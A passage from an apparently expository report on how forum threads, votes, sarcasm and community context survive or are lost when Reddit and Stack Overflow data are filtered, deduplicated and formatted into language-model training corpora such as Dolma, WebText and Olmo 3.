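The runner-up provides a cleaner comparison. In *Transformer-based Context-aware Sarcasm Detection in Conversation Threads from Social Media*, Dong, Li and Choi (2020) trained the same language model, RoBERTa, with and without the earlier messages. Adding those messages raised its average score from 67.4 to 74.4 on Reddit and from 75.2 to 78.3 on Twitter. The input was the comment, then a separator, then the earlier messages, so a single sequence of text can work if it keeps that boundary. Some of the gain may come from the longer input limit, which was 256 tokens with context and 128 without, because the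 version with context may have cut off fewer long comments.

Other teams gained nothing from the thread. One used only the final comment and came seventh on Reddit with 67.9, ahead of several teams that had used the conversation. Another added the preceding comment and scored 58.5, below the organizers' baseline of 60.0. *Computational Sarcasm Analysis on Social Media* (2022) reports that the second team got its best Reddit result with no earlier comments, although the previous message helped on Twitter. Dong and colleagues also show a sarcastic tweet that their model detected from the tweet alone but missed when given the conversation. They think the extra text acted as noise.

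In these experiments, context typically added two to seven points when it helped, and sometimes it lowered scores. One might expect a larger gain, given how often people asked for context. The programs may have been poor at using it. A person who opens a thread looks for the one remark that shows whether a comment is sarcastic, while a small network trained on a few thousand examples has to learn from scratch which remarks matter.

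### Current language models

Large language models should be much better at using a thread, because they can process all of it and draw on far more information about the subjects people joke about. Recent papers disagree about how well they detect sarcasm. *RAM-SD* (2026) says that evaluations have confirmed their "state-of-the-art performance". It adds that results depend on how the prompt is worded and that the models have trouble with cultural nuance. *Sarc7* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of seven types of sarcasm, says that language models generally do poorly.

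*Commander-GPT* (2025) is even more pessimistic. It reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often detect sarcasm badly, sometimes close to guessing, and that small models such as BERT do better after training on the task. But it concerns posts that combine words with images, and both large models are now old, so its results are weak evidence about how today's best models would read a forum comment.

A transcript of speech drops the speaker's voice, much as flattening a forum drops the thread. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) used large models to process the words, sound and video of recorded speech, and trained a classifier on the results. On an English dataset, F1 was 64.6 with words and video, and 73.3 when sound was added. Context evidently still helps recent models detect sarcasm, at least when that context is tone of voice.

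None of these results comes from giving a current model the same forum comments with and without their threads. A developer can run that comparison on a few hundred comments that people have already labeled with the whole thread in view:

1. Remove any tone tag, and ask the model whether the author meant the comment literally.
2. Ask again with the community name, then with the preceding comment as well, and then with the replies.
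3. Keep the rest of the prompt the same, and record precision and recall each time.

The comments should be newer than the model's training data. The Reddit corpus has been public for years, so a model may have been trained on its comments with "/s" still attached, which would inflate the text-only score.

### What a detector does to a whole corpus

Many of the tests above contain as many sarcastic comments as sincere ones. That balance is rare in real forums, and the difference greatly affects how far anyone can trust a detector.

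A hypothetical detector that catches 80% of sarcastic comments and wrongly flags 20% of sincere ones would score 80% on a balanced test, which is better than most of the systems in the shared task. On 100,000 comments from a forum where 1% are sarcastic, it would flag 800 of the 1,000 sarcastic comments and 19,800 of the 99,000 sincere ones. Only 800 of the 20,600 flagged comments would be sarcastic, so a flag would be right about 4% of the time.

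In general, if *p* is the share of comments that are sarcastic, *s* the share of sarcasm that the detector catches and *f* the share of sincere comments it wrongly flags, then

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies the same invented detector to 100,000 comments from each of four forums.

| Share sarcastic | Comments flagged | Flags that are right | Sarcasm among unflagged comments |
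|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,600 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 6% | 23,600 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 74,000 | 97% | 69% |

The detector is equally good in every row because a flag always multiplies the odds of sarcasm by four. Only the starting odds differ, as they do for the deadpan advice in the fern and mock-science forums.

A rate near 1% is plausible. The hand check of the Reddit corpus implies that a little over 2% of its comments are sarcastic, counting both tagged and untagged ones. Sarcasm is more common in arguments, and Khodak and colleagues cite a rate of 12% for a collection of online debates.

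In the first row, a developer who used the filter to delete sarcasm from an ordinary forum would remove 800 sarcastic comments and 19,800 sincere ones, or about 25 sincere comments for every sarcastic one. The filter would also remove some kinds of sincere comment more than others. If the detector had learned that "obviously" and exclamation marks suggest sarcasm, for example, it would tend to delete sincere comments by people who write emphatically. A developer with far more text than they need might accept this, but for a small forum with rare expertise, the loss would outweigh the benefit.

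Labeling comments loses less information than deleting them, because it keeps the text. But if the developer labeled every flagged comment in that forum "sarcastic", 96% of the labels would be wrong.

In the forum where 90% of comments are sarcastic, deleting the flagged comments leaves 26,000, of which 18,000 are sarcastic, even though the flags are almost always right. Labeling the whole forum "mostly jokes" without using the detector would describe 90% of its comments correctly and miss none of the sarcasm, so the community name is more useful there and takes less work to apply.

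Adding a second detector would still leave most flags wrong. Suppose one just as accurate as the first checks the 20,600 flagged comments from the 1% forum, and its mistakes are independent of the first's. It would flag 640 of the sarcastic comments and 3,960 of the sincere ones, so only about 14% of the comments flagged twice would be sarcastic. In practice the two detectors would often make the same mistakes, especially if both used only the wording. For 80% of flags to be right in that forum, a detector with the same recall could wrongly flag only about one in 500 sincere comments, instead of one in five.

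Saving the detector's score with each comment is therefore better than acting on a yes-or-no result. The developer can then combine the score with the joke rate for that community and set the threshold to suit the use. Many more false alarms are acceptable when the system puts a warning beside a comment than when it deletes the comment. Before relying on any threshold, the developer should check random samples of flagged and unflagged comments from each large community, since the drop between Reddit and the debate forums shows that a detector's error rates can change between forums.

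## What votes and thread position say about accuracy

People may upvote a forum comment because it is true, helpful, kind or funny, and the score doesn't show which. Developers use scores to filter training data, and Reddit's own AI search tool, Reddit Answers, favors high-scoring comments. Both uses rely on the assumption that a high score marks a good answer. Scores look promising for this purpose because they differ from comment to comment and may include votes from hundreds of readers.

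### High scores and good answers

Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, tested the assumption on 3,156,070 direct replies to 96,123 posts in 11 subreddits where people seek help with mental health. Each post had at least ten direct replies. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 10 on seven qualities: relevance, clarity, empathy, encouragement, practical suggestions, personal connection and fit with the asker's culture. The average was the reply's quality rating.

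Within each thread, the correlation between a comment's rank by upvotes and its rating was about 0.08 in size, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rank therefore accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation). With three million comments, even a link this weak is statistically reliable, but it is almost useless for judging a single comment.

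GPT-4 generally rated comments lower the further down a thread they appeared, but it rated comments in the top tenth of a thread lower than those in the next tenth. The first comment in a thread had an average rating of 5.63. Sorting by rating instead of votes would have raised that average to 7.83, which is an upper limit because GPT-4's ratings were used both to choose the comments and to grade them.

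None of the seven ratings measures accuracy, and a warm, relevant and clearly written reply can still give wrong advice about a drug. The study shows that votes are a poor guide to qualities people seeking support would probably value, but it does not show whether votes predict accuracy.

Computer code allows a stricter test, because experts can check it against known weaknesses. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) ran such a test on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Users there vote on answers, and the asker can mark one as accepted. Chen and colleagues looked for security-related Java code, kept the snippets that had at least one near-copy elsewhere on the site, and labeled them by hand. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

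The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones, but a few very popular answers can raise an average a lot. A rank-based test found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.97). In this sample, a reader could have learned almost nothing about an answer's security from its score.

Acceptance was no better an indicator, since 239 of the 536 accepted answers (45%) were insecure, the same rate as in the whole sample. Reputation, which users earn mainly through upvotes on their posts, helped a little. Of the 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 points, 71 (34%) were still insecure. The odds that such an answer is secure are about 1.6 times the odds for the whole sample.

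Many of the insecure answers did what the asker wanted. SSL/TLS, the protocols that encrypt connections between computers, had the worst results, with 355 of 505 answers insecure. A common answer was to make the program trust every certificate, which removes a connection error by turning off the check on who is at the other end. Someone who only wants the error gone will see that the code works and may upvote it, while the flaw stays invisible until an attacker uses it.

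Other answers recommended methods that experts still trusted at the time. Votes from that period still count toward the score after the advice becomes unsafe, so a pipeline needs an answer's date as well as its score. The sample also contains only code that appeared more than once, so the 45% rate may not hold for all security answers.

### Time, display order and herding

Early answers tend to score higher. In *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow*, Obaidi, Qengaj and colleagues (2026) analyzed 59,398 answers to 3,323 popular questions about Android. They divided each answer's score by the total for all answers to the same question, which makes busy and quiet threads comparable. The longer someone waited before answering, the smaller the answer's share tended to be, and this correlation of −0.50 was the strongest in the study. The share also correlated with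 the answerer's reputation (0.41) and the number of code blocks (0.26), but hardly at all with readability.

These correlations don't show that posting early causes a high score, because good programmers may answer faster. The mental health comments are evidence against that explanation, at least on Reddit. Comments from the first half hour were rated lower than those from the next half hour, yet the earliest comments in a thread received the most upvotes.

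An early comment has more time to collect votes. To isolate this effect, Ye and colleagues simulated votes that arrived at a steady rate and went at random to comments already posted. Early comments did well in the simulation but even better on Reddit. One likely reason is that a small early lead moves a comment up the page, where more people see it and vote for it.

Reddit also breaks ties in favor of the earlier comment. When Ye and colleagues broke ties at random, the top tenth of comments rated higher than the next tenth. The dip at the top therefore came from the sorting rule, not from voters preferring worse comments.

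Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, studied display order in 250 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They reconstructed the page as it stood just before each vote and tested which features of an answer predicted that someone would choose it. The strongest predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of the total words in all the answers. Length by itself had a slightly negative effect, so voters seem to favor answers that look long compared with the others, rather than long answers in general.

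Both effects grew as the number of answers rose from 2 to 20. People may stop reading carefully when a page is long, or the people who vote on long pages may be less careful to begin with. Either way, scores in the busiest threads may be less reliable measures of quality, even though those threads attract the most votes.

The author's reputation predicted little in this study, unlike in the Android one. The results may differ because Burghardt and colleagues accounted for an answer's position and score at the time of each vote. An expert's answer could gain an early lead and then benefit from being at the top.

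People were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although accepting an answer does not change its text. A pipeline that treats a high score and an accepted mark as independent recommendations therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

None of this fully separates popularity from quality, since the top answers may be there because they are the best. Experiments can separate the two by upvoting comments chosen at random, so that any later difference between those comments and the rest must come from the extra vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, by Glenski and Weninger (2016), describes a 2013 experiment of this kind by Muchnik and colleagues on a small social news site. One upvote significantly raised a comment's final score, while one downvote had little effect.

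Glenski and Weninger ran an experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Their program randomly gave each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later, it recorded the final scores, and the researchers removed the program's vote from each total.

| Random vote | Effect on average post score | Effect on average comment score |
|---|---|---|
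| One upvote | 11.02% higher | No significant change |
| One downvote | 5.15% lower | 37.4% lower |

The percentages are rough, because a few posts and comments with huge scores skew the averages. Still, one early downvote appears to have lowered a comment's expected score by more than a third. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so a single downvote in a busy thread can hide a comment from most readers. The site in the 2013 experiment listed comments by date instead of popularity, which may explain why a downvote did so little harm there.

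Humor also makes scores a less reliable measure of accuracy, since nearly every subreddit that Goyal and colleagues studied rewarded it. In the fern thread, the advice to paint the tips green had a score of 64 because readers enjoyed the joke. Keeping the votes but deleting signs of a joke, such as "/s", can be worse than deleting both, because those 64 points then look like support for painting a fern.

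### Where votes do track quality

Scores are better evidence of what people like than of what is accurate. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, defines an article's quality as the relative score it would get if every article had the same number of viewers and none of them could see how others had voted. Nobody can observe this directly, so Stoddard estimated it from votes recorded every ten minutes on five large subreddits and Hacker News, a site for sharing technology links.

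The model treats the number of votes an article receives in ten minutes as a random count (a Poisson variable, in statistical terms) with an expected value of

exp(*p* + *q* + *a* × age + *b* × log(score))

Here *p* is the effect of the article's position on the page, *q* is the article's own appeal, *a* is the effect of age on interest, and *b* is the effect of the displayed score on voters. Articles move up and down the page, and many pass through the same position. The model can compare them to estimate how many votes come from the position and how many from the article.

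Stoddard tested the method on an earlier experiment with songs by unknown artists. Participants in eight groups had seen the songs ranked by downloads, while those in a ninth had seen them in random order with no download counts. Using data from the first eight groups, the model predicted the relative number of downloads in the ninth very well.

On the real sites, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News. Few mediocre articles became highly popular, and few very good ones ended with low scores. These findings apply only to articles that received a reasonable amount of attention. About 5,000 articles appeared on Hacker News during the study, and about 1,500 of them reached the main ranking.

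Luck also mattered for articles that did reach the Hacker News ranking. Stoddard compared articles that had entered it within 30 minutes of submission and with exactly three upvotes. Those that happened to start on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page.

*GuessTheKarma*, by Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018), measured people's preferences more directly, through an online game. Players saw two images from the same subreddit, without their scores, and chose the one they preferred. About 50 people judged each of 400 pairs. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, the figure was almost 90%, although few pairs had such a large gap. Among images in the top quarter, score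 differences did little to predict which image players preferred.

The results suggest grouping scores into broad bands. If comment scores behave like image scores, the difference between 3 and 2,000 points is informative, but the difference between 1,500 and 2,000 probably isn't. Both studies measure preference, which is close to what people mean by quality in a photograph, but a popular comment about a drug dose or a visa rule can be very wrong.

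### Checking answers against the rest of the forum

Forums contain other evidence about accuracy, including what people said when someone else asked the same question. Mihaylova, Nakov and colleagues (2018), in *Fact Checking in Community Forums*, tested several kinds of evidence on 249 answers to factual questions from Qatar Living, a forum for residents of Qatar. Four people checked each answer against trusted outside sources and agreed on a label. They found 128 true answers and grouped together the other 121, which were false, partly true, uncertain or not factual.

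One person asked whether a visitor could extend a visa beyond six months. One answer gave the maximum as nine months, while two others gave six, which matched a government website. People had asked this many times on the forum, so a program could also look for the answer in other threads.

Mihaylova and colleagues trained a classifier on each kind of evidence separately, and then on combinations.

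| Evidence | Answers classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Similar answers anywhere on the forum | 65.5% |
| Web pages outside the forum | 63.5% |
| Words that show certainty, opinion or feeling | 60.6% |
| Articles by 38 trusted forum users | 60.2% |
| Other answers in the thread, and the answer's position | 53.4% |
| The author's activity on the forum | 42.6% |
| Always guessing "true" | 51.4% |
| Best combination | 72.3% |

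Searching the whole forum was the best single method. It classified 163 answers correctly, 35 more than guessing "true" every time and five more than searching the web. Using the current thread classified only five more answers correctly than guessing "true" every time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A thread may contain just a few answers, and the people who write them may all share the same mistake.

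The best combination got 180 answers right. Mihaylova and colleagues did not test it without the forum evidence, so the experiment shows how well that evidence works by itself but not how much it adds to the rest. They did not include votes as a feature. To find out what votes contribute, a developer would have to add them to the full combination and measure the change.

Agreement across a forum is good evidence only if people reached their answers separately. On Stack Overflow, Chen and colleagues found that groups of similar insecure snippets averaged 3.8 snippets, slightly more than the 3.0 in secure groups. In their sample, 109 users had reused code in answers to several questions. A program that counted each copy as a separate confirmation would have given the insecure code more support. Developers should therefore remove near-copies and repeated answers by the same author before counting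 how many people agree.

A later competition showed how hard the task was for the programs of the time. In *SemEval-2019 Task 8*, Mihaylova, Karadjov and colleagues (2019) asked teams to label Qatar Living answers as true, false or not factual. The best of 11 teams was right 81.5% of the time. Labeling every answer "not factual" would have been right 83.0% of the time, because most of the test answers were not factual. On a measure that gave the three labels equal weight, one team scored 63.5% and that simple strategy scored 33.3%.

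These systems are far weaker than current language models, which can search for a visa rule and read the official page. Forum evidence is likely to matter more where no authoritative page exists, as with a repair that only a few owners of an old machine have tried.

Replies can also correct a bad answer. Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, asked eight doctors and nine other people to assess 25 threads about diabetes, HIV and chickenpox on Reddit and two other sites. Of the 78 complete assessments, 63 (81%) fell in the top two of four bands. But the assessors judged whole threads, and the study did not test whether votes identified the best comments.

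The threads with the most inaccurate or controversial claims also contained replies that countered them. In one, a parent asked about deliberately exposing a five-month-old to chickenpox. Some people saw little harm in it, others called it dangerous, and the parent concluded that the child should be older. A system that retrieved only a comment in favor would give much worse advice than the thread did.

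### Correcting scores

A score such as the glue comment's 8 is hard to interpret by itself, but a pipeline can make it more useful by comparing it only with other scores in the same thread. Obaidi and colleagues did this by dividing each comment's score by the thread's total. The resulting share still depends on the number of comments, because an average comment has 50% in a thread of two and 5% in a thread of twenty.

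The next step is to adjust for time. The simulation by Ye and colleagues suggests a simple way to do this, which is to calculate the share of votes each comment would get if votes arrived steadily and were split equally among the comments present. Suppose the votes on the fern thread arrived during the first 24 hours. The pebble advice was the only comment for 40 minutes, then shared the next eight hours with the paint joke and the last 15 hours with both the joke and the cola advice.

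| Comment | Posted after | Score | Expected share | Actual share | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet pebbles | 20 minutes | 212 | 41% | 75% | 1.8 |
| Green paint | 1 hour | 64 | 38% | 23% | 0.6 |
| Flat cola | 9 hours | 7 | 21% | 2% | 0.1 |

The pebble advice scored higher than its early posting would explain. The method leaves the order of comments unchanged here, but in other threads it could move a late comment with a modest score to the top. It probably still favors early comments, because Ye and colleagues found that early comments gain more than steady, random voting predicts. A pipeline should break ties at random and record how many comments were tied.

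Negative scores need separate treatment because they make shares hard to interpret and differ from low positive scores in more than degree. According to Glenski and Weninger, Reddit discourages downvotes except for spam, off-topic posts and other improper material, and most comments never receive any votes. A score near 1 therefore often means that nobody voted, while a score of −30 means that many readers objected to something, which may have been a false claim, rudeness or an unpopular truth. A score of −1 may reflect one early downvote and the later votes it influenced. The developer can give clearly negative comments their own label and check a sample by hand to learn what the label means in each community.

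Corrective replies are worth saving with the comment they correct. A language model can sort replies into corrections, agreement, jokes and other remarks, though it will make mistakes. A reply's score is not enough to identify it as a correction, because replies on Reddit often outscore the comment above them. In the fern thread, dr_spore's joke had 31 points and the cola advice had only 7.

The absence of a correction is weak evidence that an answer is right. Chen and colleagues found 32 near-copies in their largest group of insecure code, and 25 of the answers had no warning in the text or the comments. Corrections can also arrive late. In one Stack Overflow thread, the accepted answer from 2011 recommended an insecure encryption method, and someone posted a secure alternative in 2013. A 2012 copy of the page would not include the alternative.

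A developer can keep only the comparisons in which extra time cannot explain the result, instead of adjusting for time. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset does this with about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, which developers can use to train a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Both comments in a pair reply directly to the same post, and the dataset labels the one with the higher score as preferred. That comment must also be the later one, because an earlier comment's lead might have come from having more time to collect votes.

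The fern thread would provide no pairs, because each later answer has a lower score than the ones before it. Suppose someone had posted "Check that the pot drains" after three hours and received 90 points. That comment would form a pair with the paint joke, which came two hours earlier and had 64 points. It would not form a pair with the pebble advice, which was earlier and scored higher, or with the cola advice, which was later and scored lower. The rule would therefore keep one of the six possible pairs among the four answers.

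The rule controls for one advantage of early comments, but the preferred comment may still have won because of a lucky early vote or a good joke. The rule also doesn't test whether the preferred comment is accurate. In a dataset built the same way from Stack Overflow, a short answer that switches off certificate checks could outscore an earlier, secure answer, and a model trained on that pair could learn to prefer the insecure code.

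## Turning forum threads into training documents

A pipeline can keep votes, community names and reply structure only if it receives them. An archive or a licensed data feed can supply them as separate fields. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) shows an archived Reddit record with fields for the author, the subreddit and the post's address. The record comes from Pushshift, which archived Reddit posts and comments for years. According to Community Data Science, a research group, Pushshift wound down after Reddit cut off third-party access in 2023, and ArcticShift now publishes the old archive and collects new data. KaraKaraWitch's *OKReddit* offers 6.5 TiB of submissions and comments from selected subreddits, covering 2005 to 2023.

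A web crawl starts from the page instead. The community name is typically in a header, the score is next to a button, and the layout shows which comment replies to which. Simple text extraction outputs the words in order and drops the layout. On the fern page, dr_spore's joke would lose its indentation, and the score of 212 might remain as an unexplained number.

Later cleaning often removes the header too. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open training corpus of three trillion tokens, most of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The cleaning software deleted paragraphs that recurred across many pages. These made up about 70% of all paragraphs, and most were headers and navigation text. A forum's name at the top of every page is this kind of text. But Dolma keeps each page's web address as its identifier, and a Reddit address contains the subreddit's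 name, so a developer can still recover it.

### What the filters remove

Pipelines then apply "quality filters", a term that Soldaini and colleagues dislike because the rules don't measure how informative a text is. One of Dolma's rules for web pages removes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. On the fern page, this would delete the usernames, the flair and the scores. It would also delete "Paint the tips green. /s", because the tag comes after the full stop. The deadpan cola advice has no tag, so it would stay, even though readers are less likely to recognize it as a joke.

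Dolma's documentation also describes a coarser version of the rule that drops a whole page if more than half of its lines lack final punctuation. Usernames and button labels alone could make a thread of short comments fail that test.

For the Reddit part of Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues used Pushshift's records, so they had the votes and community names. They removed:

- comments shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400, and anything over 40,000
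- comments with a score below 3
- posts that authors had deleted, moderators had removed or authors had marked as adult
- everything from 26,123 subreddits that were banned or had a lot of sexual or otherwise adult material.

This left 377 million documents with 89 billion tokens, about 3% of the corpus.

The length rule probably affects jokes most. Every comment in the fern thread has fewer than 100 characters and the glue comment has about 300, so all of them would be too short to keep. But the rule also removes laughter and one-line corrections, so a long deadpan joke can pass without the short replies that showed it was a joke.

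None of the other rules targets insincerity. The list of excluded subreddits wasn't designed to find joke communities. Soldaini and colleagues explain the score threshold by noting that low scores are more common deep in a thread and on posts likely to start heated arguments. They don't present the threshold as a test of accuracy, and votes would be a poor measure of it.

### Removing duplicates

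Reddit users sometimes repost the same passage word for word as a joke, a habit known as copypasta. Dolma removes identical documents partly to reduce this. Someone who sees a rant for the tenth time knows the poster isn't serious, but a model trained on the one remaining copy doesn't have the repetition as evidence. That copy may also come from a community where few people were joking.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a more thorough process for web pages. When several pages have identical text, the pipeline keeps an arbitrary one. If a satire site and an unlabeled repost had the same text, it could keep either address. Among near-copies, it keeps the most recently crawled, which is useful for forums because a later copy may contain corrections.

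The last step removes every occurrence of any passage of at least 500 bytes (about 500 characters of English) that appears more than once. On forums where people quote the post they are answering, this could delete a long post and its quotation, leaving only the reply.

### Signals that select text and then disappear

Votes can also determine which text enters a corpus, even when the corpus doesn't record them. OpenAI built WebText, the training collection for its 2019 model GPT-2, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (Reddit's name for points from votes). The votes were for the posts, but the collection contained the linked pages rather than the discussions about them. An Onion article that did well on r/TheOnion could qualify as easily as a news report. The training text didn't show which community had shared a page or how many people had voted for the post.

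OpenWebText2, an open successor to WebText, preserves more of this evidence. Its *WebText Background* describes a filtered version, made from submissions with a score of at least 3, and another version that contains all the scraped pages with their Reddit metadata. The filtered version has 17.1 million documents. OpenWebText2's *Dataset Replication* lists the stored fields, which include the subreddit, score, title and date of every submission that linked to a page. A developer could use these fields to find pages shared only on r/TheOnion and remove or label them. Unless someone does this, a model trained on the page text gets no more context than it would from WebText.

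DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project that compared ways of filtering web text, used forum posts as a model of good writing. It trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of preferred text. These were instruction-response pairs for training AI assistants, and high-scoring posts from r/explainlikeimfive, where people explain things in simple language. DCLM then ran the classifier on a huge collection of web pages and kept the highest-scoring tenth.

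Votes and a community name therefore influenced which pages DCLM kept, even pages that had nothing to do with Reddit. The classifier's only input was the text, so it could learn how popular explanations are worded but not whether an explanation is sincere or correct. People on r/shittyaskscience often imitate that style, so their answers might score well.

Within each topic, the *Olmo 3* pipeline discards the 40% of text with the lowest quality scores and repeats the highest-scoring text up to seven times. If a fake explanation received a very high score, the model could train on it seven times.

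### Dolma's comparison of thread formats

After filtering, a developer has to choose a linearization. Soldaini and colleagues tested three for Reddit:

- **Single comments:** every submission and comment is a separate document, with no link to the rest of its thread.
- **Partial threads:** comments from the same thread form a dialogue, up to a maximum depth in the reply tree. Submissions remain separate, so the dialogue doesn't include the opening post.
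- **Full threads:** a submission and all its comments form one document, with indentation like that in computer code to show who is replying to whom.

Dolma's developers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and compared them as training progressed. Single comments gave the best results, so Dolma uses that format, even though it loses the most context. The paper plots the results as curves without a table of scores, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to tell.

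The curves cover six sets of multiple-choice questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a situation; in PIQA, the better way to do a physical task; and in WinoGrande, the person or thing that a word refers to. ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and SciQ contain science questions. The models received no worked examples, and each model's choice was the answer it ranked as most likely.

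These tests could easily miss a loss of sincerity cues. As with *TruthfulQA*, a model could repeat jokes as advice and still score well. PIQA comes closest to the problem, but its wrong answers aren't a sample of what people post as jokes. The questions also come without a forum thread, so they can't test whether a model has learned to use replies to recognize a joke.

Soldaini and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text from other sources, including web pages, encyclopedia articles and posts on 4chan, an anonymous forum. These measurements don't show whether a model treats jokes as advice, because a model scores better on a held-out forum page containing a joke when it assigns that joke a higher probability.

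As Soldaini and colleagues describe them, none of the three formats adds a community name or score to the text. The experiment therefore measured how the arrangement of replies affected general ability, not whether context helps a model recognize insincerity.

The paper also does not establish why single comments worked better than threads. It suggests that the artificial formatting of threads may have harmed training, or that threads may have brought in short and repetitive comments. A developer could fix the formatting with a simpler layout and the repetition with a better filter. Thread length may also have mattered, because the models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time and a long thread would not have fit.

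A more direct test would use the same comments in every format, and then ask each model questions that had received both a joke and a sincere answer. The questions would have to come from threads outside the training data. For each question *q*, with sincere answer *a* and joke *j*, the developer could calculate

margin = log *P*(*a* | *q*)/*n*ₐ − log *P*(*j* | *q*)/*n*ⱼ

where *P* is the probability the model gives to an answer and *n* is the number of tokens in it. Dividing by length keeps the shorter answer from winning merely because it is short. A higher average margin would mean that the format had made sincere answers more likely relative to jokes. People would need to label the answers with the original threads in view.

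### Keeping the path of replies

Researchers who build chatbots have more reason to keep threads together, because they want a model to learn how one remark follows from another. In *A Repository of Conversational Datasets*, Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019) paired each Reddit comment with the chain of comments above it, making 727 million examples from 3.7 billion comments. Each example stores the comment, the one it answers and the earlier ones in separate fields, so the boundaries stay clear. It also stores the names of the two most recent authors.

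Henderson and colleagues kept a comment and its reply only if each had between 9 and 128 characters. Soldaini and colleagues adapted this filtering code for Dolma but changed the limits so much that no comment can pass both filters. The earlier dataset has short jokes and retorts with their context, while Dolma has long comments without context.

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) used a similar format to train Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot. The model learned to write each of 1.5 billion comments from the thread that led to it. The comments contain 56.8 billion tokens and the context another 88.8 billion, so an average comment of 38 tokens came with 59 tokens of context. Including the context raised the amount of text to process to about 2.6 times that of the comments alone.

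The filters again affected which signals survived. Roller and colleagues removed any comment containing a web address, along with all the replies below it. They also dropped comments more than seven levels deep or longer than 128 tokens. People who correct bad advice often link to a source, so the web address rule could remove a correction and leave the advice.

BlenderBot's results can't be compared directly with Dolma's, because people evaluated BlenderBot by judging which chatbot they would rather talk to and which sounded more human. A chatbot might do well on both questions by joking along with its user, but a model that joked when asked for medical advice would be dangerous.

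Another way to turn a branching thread into a single sequence is to keep only its longest chain of comments. Soldaini and colleagues report that the developers of OPT, an open language model, did this, which reduced their Reddit data by 66%. In the fern thread, the longest chain consists of the cola advice and the joke about diet cola. The rule would discard the pebble advice, which had the highest score but no replies.

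### Packing documents together

Language models usually train on sequences of a fixed length, so pipelines pack several short documents into one sequence with a marker between them. *Olmo 3* uses sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of its training. Reddit documents in Dolma average about 236 tokens, so one sequence would hold around 35 of them. If the pipeline shuffles its documents, the text before a comment will probably come from an unrelated thread or website. Some training programs block the model from using text from neighboring documents, which prevents confusion but doesn't restore the missing thread.

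A pipeline may have to split a long thread, and the second piece might then start in the middle of an argument, without the original question. To avoid this, a developer can repeat the question at the start of each piece or split the thread only between top-level comments.

### Rewriting threads as quiz questions

A newer method replaces the thread with text written by another model. *Olmo 3* describes one such dataset, Reddit-to-Flashcards. The developers chose subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turn pairs of submissions and comments into multiple-choice questions with answers. This produced 21.6 billion tokens, and they used 5.9 billion of them in midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that concentrates on selected data.

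In a smaller trial, the developers continued training a model on 10 billion tokens. When half of these came from the flashcards, the model scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than when all of them came from ordinary web pages. Scores on a group of other non-science tests rose by more than 2 points. Some of the gain may come from practice with the multiple-choice format, which the flashcards and the tests share.

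Choosing academic subreddits probably reduces the number of jokes, but rewriting can make the remaining ones harder to detect. If GPT-4o-mini turned the fern question with the cola advice into a question whose correct answer was "flat cola", it would remove the odd wording and the remark about Sundays that signal the joke. GPT-4o-mini might also recognize the joke and write a sensible question instead, which would improve the data. The exam scores don't show how often either happens.

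The community name determines which threads enter this process, but *Olmo 3* does not mention including the name or the score in the finished questions. A developer using this method should save the original comment's identifier with each question, so that someone can trace a strange answer back to its thread. It would also help to give the rewriting model the community name, score and replies, and to let it reject a comment that looks insincere.

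### What closed laboratories disclose

Much less is known about the companies that keep their training data secret. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed what several had disclosed by 2023. OpenAI had said that GPT-4's data came from the internet and from third-party providers. Google listed conversational data among the sources for PaLM 2 but gave too little detail to show how it had processed that data. Soldaini and colleagues found almost no information about the training data for Anthropic's Claude.

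Google can get forum data directly through its deal with Reddit, but the deal does not show which fields Google uses in training. Even if the feed included every score and community name, Google could train on the comments alone. It might use the scores only to select comments, as in Dolma, or place a label before each comment. Google reported using special tokens in PaLM 2's training to control toxicity, so at least one closed laboratory has labeled training text, though for another purpose.

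A model's behavior can't settle the question either. A model that can imitate r/shittyaskscience on request may have learned the style from comments labeled with the subreddit's name or from articles about the subreddit.

### The fern thread in three formats

Splitting the fern thread into single comments produces five documents. One contains only "Mine will only drink diet", with nothing to show what it means or that it was a reply.

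In a format that keeps the path of replies, there are four documents, one for each comment. The document for dr_spore's joke reads:

```
Why are my fern's tips going brown?
Give it half a cup of flat cola on Sundays. Mine has never looked better.
Mine will only drink diet.
```

As a full indented thread, everything is in one document:

```
Why are my fern's tips going brown?
    Dry air. Stand the pot on a tray of wet pebbles.
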